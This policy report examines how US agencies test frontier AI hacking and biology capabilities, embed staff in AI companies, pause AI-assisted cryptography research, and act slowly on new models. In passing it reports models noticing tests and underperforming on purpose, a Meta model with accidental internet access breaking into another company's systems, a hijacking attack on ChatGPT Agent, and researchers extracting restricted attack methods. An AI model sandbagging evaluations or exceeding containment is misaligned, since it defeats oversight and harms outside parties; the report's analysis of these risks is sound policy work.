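Testers cannot responsibly make a pathogen with a model's help to see whether the advice works, so they use substitutes. They can ask the model questions about laboratory work, have specialists grade its advice, or recruit volunteers to attempt a harmless procedure that needs similar skills. In the volunteer trials, some people use the model and others have only the internet. The difference between the two groups' success rates is called uplift.

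Uplift is close to what an agency wants to know, but measuring it is slow and expensive. A laboratory trial may take weeks and need new volunteers each time, whereas a hacking test can run many times over a weekend. Uplift trials therefore tend to use small groups. If 8 of 20 people succeeded with the model and 4 of 20 without it, the difference could well be due to chance.

CAISI's two science tests measure general knowledge and reasoning, including physics, and are weak evidence of weapons capability. But DeepSeek's model was only five or six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on them. An agency shouldn't assume that the several-month gap in hacking also holds for biology, where an open-weight model may catch up sooner.

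### The secret American benchmark

Executive Order 14409 requires a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber abilities but doesn't specify the kind of test. Outsiders don't know the tasks, the computing budget, the number of attempts or the pass mark.

Developers' own thresholds give some idea of what such a line might look like. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber security. It found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems, and it scored 100% on ExploitBench.

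A perfect score also means the benchmark can no longer distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a stronger model. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). If the government set its threshold as a fixed score on fixed tests, every new frontier model would probably pass it before long. The order tells agencies to "develop and maintain" the process, so they can replace old tests, but outsiders won't know whether they have.

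Testers have strong reasons to hide the questions, and also the pass mark, since a developer that knew it could aim just below it, but they have much less reason to hide their method. UK AISI published the design of Zero Energy and admitted the mistake with the router, so readers can discount the result. If the NSA's testers made a similar mistake, nobody outside would find out, even though it could subject a developer to an unwarranted review or let a dangerous model go unreviewed.

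A disagreement in June shows how hard it is to measure what a model can do. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the NSA's director, Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA declined to comment. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate steps of an attack, and a score for each would settle the disagreement.

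The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to taking AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Officials could partly answer this objection by publishing the number of tasks, the token budget, the state of the safeguards and the margin of error, while keeping the questions and the pass mark secret. CAISI published those details about DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, before officials told it to pause its reports on model reviews.

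### From this model to the next

All these tests measure what a model can do on the day of the test. An agency that needs 200 days to build a defence also needs a forecast of what the next model will be able to do.

CAISI's scale offers one way to forecast what models will be able to do. GPT-5 scored about as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the best American models gained roughly 460 points in about eight months. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves a certain hacking task 10% of the time, or odds of 1 to 9. If the pace held for another eight months, the odds would rise 12.5 times, and a new model would solve the task about 58% of the time. With this forecast, officials could start work on the defence while the attack still usually failed. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and CAISI fits its own line to many more. Other measures are also rising quickly, including the evaluation group METR's estimate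 of how long a task models can complete.

The method doesn't work when no model has ever solved the task, as with CyScenarioBench in 2025, because the formula can't quantify the task's difficulty. Testers couldn't tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy whether success was two months or two years away.

Partial credit helps. The average number of steps on The Last Ones was rising before any model finished the range, so that score contained some warning. Sorting tasks by difficulty is another approach, but it depends on the sorting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

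| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. The labels evidently don't match how difficult the tasks are for models, so progress up the levels doesn't reliably predict when a model will solve an elite task.

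### What access to unfinished models adds

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. An agency that tests several checkpoints can see a skill grow during a single training run, without waiting for the next release.

UK AISI published one such result after testing a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in May 2026, about a month after its first report. The new version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

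The first of those changes is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a constant success rate of 45% would get three or fewer successes in ten attempts about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing, because no model had completed that range before. An agency that relied on the April test would have been wrong about Cooling Tower within weeks.

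Tests of early checkpoints can also understate a model's capabilities. A half-trained model may not yet have learned to use tools or follow long instructions, so its scores can hide knowledge that becomes useful after a little more training. To detect that knowledge, testers would have to do some of the training themselves or ask the company for its results. This is another reason officials reportedly prefer models close to launch.

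Testers can also preview what later models may do cheaply by giving a current model a larger computing budget. A model that fails with 10 million tokens may succeed with a billion, at a price that few criminals would pay, but the price tends to fall with later models. A typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and took 42.6 hours, according to Zorz, and GPT-6.2 Astra cut the cost by about 60%. An agency that sees a model succeed at high cost can therefore reasonably plan for the same success to become cheap. The agency doesn't strictly need early access to run such tests, but a developer has the computing power for them and can start before release.

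Company researchers may also notice progress that no test would catch. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre about much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Models would have scored zero on a benchmark that asked them to break modern encryption. The warning came from people who understood the research, and it led the NSA to publish its own warning earlier than even the companies had anticipated.

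### Where tests mislead

A model may notice that it is in a test, since a network with no users and a single obvious goal doesn't look much like a real one. It may then behave differently than it would for a customer or someone who had stolen it. It may also underperform on purpose. Testers can look for this by giving a model the same problem under several descriptions and comparing the scores, but this check would miss a model that underperformed on every version.

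Set tasks also leave out much of a real operation. A spy may have to stay hidden in a network for months while staff change passwords and investigate odd traffic. Zero Energy is small, has no real users and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. Some of these differences make the test harder than reality, because real networks are full of forgotten old systems that an attacker can use.

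RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests to include active defenders and finds that capture-the-flag puzzles may soon stop being informative. It also reports that one model used progress another model had made on the same target. Testers who don't fully reset a range between attempts could therefore overrate the second model.

Tests on working systems avoid some of these problems. UK AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform for security flaws. It found several real ones, including one in the cloud setup that let an attacker impersonate other users. This is good evidence that the models are useful to defenders. But nobody knows how many flaws the models missed, so testers can't calculate a success rate to compare with the next model's.

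More realistic tests are also harder to contain. Nolan describes a hacking test in which a contractor's setup error gave a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, unintended internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems. UK AISI is building new network controls and live monitoring after its own models acted against outsiders in July.

A benchmark for hacking doesn't measure a model's ability in other fields. The American threshold leaves out biology, and it might even miss the progress on encryption, because a model can be very good at the mathematics behind encryption without being any better at breaking into computers.

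## Agency staff and joint research inside the companies

A government cryptographer working inside a company might notice progress on breaking encryption that a hacking benchmark would miss. Spotting such progress is the main attraction of embedding agency staff in a developer's research. Embedding can take several forms, and those that involve staff less deeply in the research are already fairly common.

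### People, teams and shared information

The closest form of collaboration is secondment, in which an agency lends a specialist to a company. American law already allows this through the Defense Department's public-private talent exchange, under which a civilian employee can work at a company, or a company employee at the department, initially for up to two years. The department's employee must then stay in government for twice the length of the secondment. A company employee working at the department may not see non-public information that would be commercially valuable to the company. The NSA is part of the department, so it could presumably lend a cryptographer to OpenAI or Google, but there is no public record of such a placement at a frontier developer.

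Company researchers can also get security clearances, which let them see the classified information a particular job requires. OpenAI said in January 2025 that researchers with clearances would advise the national laboratories on using its models for nuclear security. A cleared researcher can explain a result to an agency and hear why it matters, but can't repeat the classified part of the conversation to colleagues.

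Joint red teams, which attack a product to find its weaknesses, have produced the clearest public results. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI's staff had examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They found two software flaws, which OpenAI's engineers at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI's team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the model, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff didn't need to work in OpenAI's offices to find this attack, which the company had missed. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

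AI developers and government agencies each have threat intelligence, or information about attackers and their methods, that the other lacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the company had informed the authorities. An agency may know which of a developer's employees or suppliers a foreign intelligence service is trying to reach.

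Security research that no company would fund alone is harder to find. Protecting model weights from a foreign state might require new hardware and years of work, and a company that funded this alone would share the benefit with its competitors and the country. The company also couldn't test the result against realistic attacks without knowing how a foreign intelligence service works.

### The partnerships in NSPM-11

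President Trump made most of these activities official policy in June 2026. In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, he gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The aim is to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The text lists six things the partnerships "may include", so officials could leave out any of them.

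| Item in section 4(c) | What it could involve | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat intelligence | Warning a company that spies are targeting its staff or servers | The NSA says it is helping companies against foreign spies, without details |
| Joint red-team exercises | Attacking a company's model or network together | Civilian testers already do this with models, but no known exercise under the memorandum |
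| Help with personnel vetting | Checking staff against intelligence files | None known |
| Joint security research that companies can't undertake alone | New ways to protect weights from a foreign state | The NSA mentions research with the companies, but names no project |
| Better physical and cyber security at data centres | Advice on guards, equipment and networks | None known |
| Technical support like that for defence contractors | Scans for weak points and filters that block malicious web addresses | The NSA offers these to defence contractors, with no announced extension to AI developers |

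The best evidence that partnerships exist is an NSA statement from 8 December, reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The NSA said foreign intelligence services were targeting the companies' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the companies on a collective defence "while simultaneously advancing research that improves national security". It didn't name the companies or mention the memorandum, so the statement doesn't show which of the six items are under way.

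Vetting job applicants is probably the most sensitive item. A company can check an applicant's references, but it can't search intelligence files, and the theft case against a former Google employee shows why it might want help. But an agency that advises on hiring gains some influence over who does the research. If it warns a company about an applicant and can't disclose the reason, the company must either trust the agency or take a risk it can't assess, and if the company withdraws an offer, the applicant may never learn why.

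Trump also told the agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable". Without coordination, the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and CAISI could each ask a developer to explain the same model.

### A reserve of outside experts

Section 5(b) would bring company experts to the government. Trump gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, the same 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Its members would work outside government and help with AI problems "as needed". Officials could meet that deadline by holding a planning meeting. There is no public sign that the reserve has any members, and the memorandum does not settle their pay, clearances or conflict-of-interest rules.

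Clearances would matter most in an emergency. Investigators can take months to approve someone, so a reserve that began the process after a warning would often be too late. Members would have to get their clearances in advance and keep them current, even if the government never called on them.

The US Army already has a small version of such a reserve. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer, as part-time lieutenant colonels in a unit called Detachment 201. They advise the Army while their companies compete for government contracts, so a larger reserve would need firm rules on which decisions its members may influence.

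Rosen and Covino's IAPS memo proposes that CAISI regularly evaluate companies' internal models, which would require more permanent staff to follow each company's work between releases. CAISI's budget wouldn't pay for many such people. Horizon already runs fellowships that place technical specialists in government offices, and its guide to AI security roles encourages others to apply for federal jobs.

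Low federal pay is an obstacle to this work. Most federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, while the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. In section 5(a) of NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers, which can raise an offer above the usual cap but still leave it far below OpenAI's average stock award.

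### The Data Encryption Standard

The NSA has worked with private researchers on a sensitive technology before. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for a cipher that businesses and civilian agencies could use to protect their data. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. IBM submitted the only serious candidate. The bureau had little expertise in cryptography, so it asked the NSA to assess IBM's submission. The resulting cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

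The agency wanted a shorter key. Johnson (1998), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War*, a classified history that the NSA later released in part, writes that the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys:

- Possible 56-bit keys = 2<sup>56</sup> ≈ 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>
- Reduction from 64 bits = 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 times fewer keys

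*Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Diffie and Hellman, 1977) argued that the 56-bit key used by the Data Encryption Standard (DES) was too short. It described a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, that could try every key in 20 hours. Only a large organisation could have afforded one, and the NSA was the obvious candidate. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

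The agency also helped strengthen the cipher in another way. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each of which uses eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, to replace groups of bits with other bits. An attacker can encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compare the scrambled versions. If the tables are badly chosen, some differences between the scrambled versions appear much more often than chance would produce, and these patterns reveal parts of the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published this method, called differential cryptanalysis, in 1990 and found that it worked surprisingly badly against DES. Their best attack on the full cipher needed about 2<sup>47</sup> (140 trillion) chosen messages, which made it impractical.

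Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength against Attacks* (1994) that the designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the cipher's substitution tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed a powerful way to attack other ciphers.

Accounts differ on how much of the improvement came from the agency. Johnson says the NSA worked closely with IBM to strengthen the tables. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which investigated in 1978, concluded that IBM had designed the cipher and that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the tables. Coppersmith's account suggests that IBM found the attack on its own. In any case, the NSA understood the attack well over a decade before academics published it, and allowed a public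 standard to resist it.

In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which the tables had no special protection against. Outsiders still can't tell whether the NSA had failed to foresee it in the 1970s or had chosen not to strengthen the tables against it.

### Voluntary review and lost trust

IBM and the NSA wouldn't explain the tables, so many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness in them. The critics were right to worry about the key, but they learned in the 1990s that the tables had no hidden weakness.

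Meanwhile, the NSA had begun to worry about academic research. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to warn a professional society that publishing cryptographic work might break export law. The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after protests. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then asked universities to help find a compromise.

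In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could suggest changes or ask them not to publish. A five-person advisory committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director, would consider disputes, but authors would keep the final decision. Davida was the only member of the group who voted against the plan, arguing that even voluntary limits would harm research.

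Many researchers took part, and the public study of cryptography kept growing. But the system couldn't reliably keep a paper secret. In 1989 Xerox withheld Ralph Merkle's paper on new ciphers, reportedly because the NSA objected. An outside reader gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The NSA's reputation got much worse in 2013, when press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden said that it had put a secret weakness into a standard for generating random numbers. NIST, which had published the standard in 2006, withdrew it. This was more serious than keeping quiet about DES, and it made the NSA's later assurances harder to believe. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization rejected Simon and Speck, two ciphers the NSA had designed. Some delegates from allied countries feared the agency was promoting them because it could break them. Nobody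 had shown that it could, and the rejected ciphers may have been good.

### Claude's attack on HAWK

In the 1970s, the government's cryptographers knew about attacks that academics didn't. AI companies can now find such attacks themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than people use in practice.

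The other was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK's designers had proposed it as a standard that would resist attacks by quantum computers, and it was fairly far along in its evaluation. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Green (2026) explains that the attack roughly halves the scheme's security in bits, so breaking a version meant to require 2<sup>128</sup> steps would take about 2<sup>64</sup>. That is still an enormous number, and the designers could restore the security by doubling the key size, but bigger keys would remove much of the efficiency that was HAWK's selling point. Anthropic's code took a few hours to break a deliberately weakened version that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge.

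Green was worried mainly because the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude had combined tools that specialists already knew. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. A foreign intelligence service with a similar model could easily afford that.

Nobody was using HAWK to protect real data, so Anthropic could publish the attack without putting users at risk, and the designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. There is no public sign that the NSA had found the weakness first, but given the agency's history with DES, its silence is poor evidence that it hadn't.

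### The reported request to pause

The next discoveries affected cryptography that people do use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government "promptly" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. Even so, they are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

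By then, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* had reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography. The New York Times had later reported that the NSA asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the Times report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. If that account is right, such a team would be closer to embedding than anything the companies have announced.

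Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google had paused its cryptography research too. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, reports that Google's research came almost to a standstill in November. One of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but found it unclear whether every company complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

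The sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering further rules:

- People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant findings in AI-assisted code-breaking.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that they are already doing something like the last of these by strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models.

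On 8 December, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). As DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) points out, the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Its statement doesn't rule out such a request, since an official could believe that a pause in one field protects technology without slowing it. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming one when he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and "who sees what when".

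The pauses are well supported, since several outlets reported them from their own sources. The claim that the NSA asked for them depends on anonymous sources, though no company has denied it. The evidence for the proposed rules is the weakest, and the rules could still change.

### Would an embedded cryptographer have helped?

The encryption discoveries offer mixed support for embedding agency staff in the companies. They confirm that unreleased models can produce findings a security agency urgently needs. But the companies recognised what they had found and reported it, apparently without any agency staff on their research teams. An embedded cryptographer might have saved days or weeks, but outsiders cannot work out how much time because the companies are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

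A specialist from the NSA would be most useful where company staff can't recognise the danger. That is more likely with nuclear weapons, where the relevant facts are secret, than with cryptography, which academics have studied openly for 50 years. Even in cryptography, the NSA might know that a result which looks minor would complete an attack it has partly developed. The specialist could then ask the company to treat the result carefully, but probably couldn't explain why.

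Seconding agency staff to companies leads to conflicts of loyalty. Suppose a seconded cryptographer learns that a company's model has found a flaw in a widely used cipher. The company may want to publish the flaw so that its customers can protect themselves, while the agency, which both protects and breaks codes, may want time to exploit it abroad. The cryptographer depends on the agency for their career and on the trust of company colleagues for their daily work. IBM's designers faced a mild form of this conflict when they kept quiet for nearly 20 years about how they had chosen the tables in the Data Encryption Standard, and so couldn't answer critics who accused them of helping to sabotage it.

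Clearances would also divide research teams. AI companies employ experts from many countries, and the US government normally gives clearances only to citizens. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers' own work could be classified at a level that would bar them from reading it. The company would then lose the help of those who understood the discovery best, and some of them might take that knowledge to an employer in another country.

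The difference in pay creates a less visible conflict of interest, because an official who hopes for a job at the company may hesitate to report its mistakes. Moving from government to a company is normal and legal. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after leaving office. Seconded defence employees must stay in government for twice the length of their assignment, which delays such moves and helps the agency keep the knowledge they gained. Rotating staff among several companies might do more to prevent favouritism, though each newcomer would need time to understand the research.

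An agency that can see research may also start to steer it. This happened with cryptography in 1980, when the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, that it wouldn't fund part of his work because the NSA wanted to fund it. VandeHei reported in 2026 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", but also called the handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive.

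Critics of the pause say it will fail because other countries can do the same mathematics. Christopher Soghoian, a cyber security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer coordination between AI companies and agencies, and careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use. But it opposes slowing the research itself, because people come to trust ciphers that survive attacks. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large technology companies and independent experts also think research controls would harm national security.

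The case for a pause is stronger than these objections suggest if the main danger is theft. A spy can't steal an attack nobody has developed, and replacing the cryptography in millions of systems takes years. A short delay could be worthwhile while companies improve their security. But it also hinders defenders, who need to know which systems to replace first. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead, although the lead in cryptography may differ from the lead in general ability.

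The most serious long-term harm may be that researchers report less. Embedding agency staff works only if researchers tell them about surprising results early, while still unsure what the results mean. If an early conversation can end in a ban on their research or on reading their own papers, researchers have a reason to wait or to work on something else. The 1981 system reduced this problem by letting authors make the final decision. Requiring researchers to show their work to the NSA first, and to hold clearances, would take much of that decision away from them.

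## How long the state takes to act on what it learns

In April 2026 Anthropic told several American agencies about Claude Mythos before any outsider could use it, but CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, didn't get full access until June. An earlier warning wouldn't have given CISA access sooner unless someone had also decided sooner to grant it.

The use lag is the time between a capability first existing in a developer's laboratory and a state agency using it in its work. It has seven stages, which can overlap or happen in a different order.

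### From the laboratory to an agency's work

1. Learning of the capability. The company has to notice it and decide whom to tell. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives no dates for the briefings.
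2. Getting access. Officials can learn from a briefing what a model can do, but they need the model itself to find the flaws in their own systems. The NSA had Mythos within 12 days of its announcement, while CISA waited about 64 days for full access.
3. Security approval. The government checks both the company and the product. The Defense Department took 18 months to vet Anthropic before clearing it to support top secret projects. In June 2025 officials also approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. New models can follow quickly once a service has that approval. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported on 4 August that agencies could use GPT-5.6 through a version of ChatGPT with FedRAMP approval. That was 26 days after OpenAI released the model.
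4. Purchase. An agency has to find the money, choose a supplier and agree on terms. Anthropic and the Defense Department exchanged emails about contract language for 90 days, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, without reaching an agreement.
5. Installation on classified networks. Engineers can't update a Claude model as they would ordinary software, so each new model replaces the old one completely. Cloud companies and the Defense Department test it again before the department approves it for operations. The agency also needs the right version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests, instead of Claude Gov, the version for government users.
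6. Training. Staff have to learn what the model does well and when to distrust it. In section 5(c) of NSPM-11, Trump gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to develop a curriculum and start using it. That is a deadline, and measured durations for this stage are hard to find.
7. Changed plans. Somebody with authority has to move staff, repair a system or drop a plan that the new capability has made unsafe. A week after CISA got full access to Mythos, it still had no clear guidance from the White House on using it, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

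These durations come from different cases, so adding them together wouldn't give a typical use lag. Agencies can also skip some stages. The Defense Department began using Claude Gov through other companies' platforms in March 2025, three months before Claude's FedRAMP approval and four months before Anthropic's own contract with the department. A partner with existing approvals can therefore save an agency months. The 18 months of vetting don't recur with every model, but the department does have to test each new one.

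### Mythos from April to July 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. The company gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix software flaws before attackers could exploit them.

- Before 7 April: Anthropic briefs officials. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) names CISA and the Commerce Department, along with "a broader array of actors". A company official won't say whether the Pentagon is among them.
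- 7 April: Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing. More than 40 organisations get access.
- 16 April: The White House and Anthropic are discussing how the government could use the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).
- 17 April: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meets senior White House officials.
- 19 April: Axios reports that the NSA is using Mythos Preview. News reports from about this time say that NASA has begun to use it too.
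- 21 April: Axios reports that CISA still has no access.
- About 10 June: CISA gets full access to Mythos Preview.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department imposes its export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic cuts off all customers to make sure it complies, according to Axios.
- Later in June: Parts of the NSA lose Mythos 5.
- By July: A CISA team is using Mythos to scan government software and has found a "large number" of flaws, according to anonymous sources cited by CPO Magazine.

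The NSA moved quickly, even though its parent department was trying to remove Anthropic's products from its systems at the time. Anthropic told CISA about Mythos Preview before announcing it, but CISA waited about nine weeks for full access. Mythos 5 was out by 12 June, so Mythos Preview was Anthropic's newest model for at most a few days after CISA got full access.

It isn't clear who left CISA off the original list. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* describes an agency in a weak position to ask for more. CISA hadn't replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025, and Trump's next budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs, though the agency's acting director planned to hire more than 300 people. One industry source said CISA was "at the table, not in the game". Another said that companies struggled to work out whom at CISA to share threat intelligence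 with. That would slow a response even if the agency had every new model the day it was released.

The NSA lost Mythos 5 for a different reason. Amazon's researchers had got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted attack methods, and Amazon's chief executive raised this with the Treasury Secretary, according to a Fortune report cited in International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. That complaint led to the export controls. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. It also cites an official who, according to an Economist editor, said the NSA's red teams had been allowed to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing. If so, a team testing the NSA's internal network security depended on a company programme that officials could disrupt by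 accident.

The table sorts the delays by cause.

| Delay | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| From the capability's first appearance to the briefings | Unknown | Lack of warning |
| From the announcement to NSA use | At most 12 days | Access and approval after the warning |
| From the announcement to CISA's full access | About 64 days | Decisions about access after the warning |
| From CISA's full access to clear White House guidance | More than a week | Decisions about use after the warning |
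| Loss of Mythos 5 by parts of the NSA | Unknown | Export controls |

Every delay with a known length came after the warning. The delay before the warning, in the first row, could still be the longest. An agency with staff inside Anthropic might have learned of the capability weeks earlier. But CISA had been briefed and still waited two months, so embedding staff would have done little for it on its own.

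### The dispute over limits on military use

Some of the delay stems from a dispute that began before Mythos was a product. Claude was the first commercial language model that officials authorised for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

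On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the department might exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and signed a formal designation on 3 March.

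The Pentagon's main argument was about who controls the military's tools. Hegseth told Amodei that suppliers would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo behind the designation, argued that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. He also described a December meeting where the company's leaders said the department would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to its limits. That would be a serious problem in combat. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military can't plan properly around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

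Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The company also gave evidence that it couldn't see the department's questions to an installed model, change the model or shut it down, so the two limits existed only in the contract.

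The Pentagon could reasonably choose another supplier because it wanted tools without conditions, but it didn't need a supply chain designation to do that. The law that Hegseth cited defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. By August, the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and they relied instead on a lack of trust in the company. The department's behaviour also makes the sabotage claim hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

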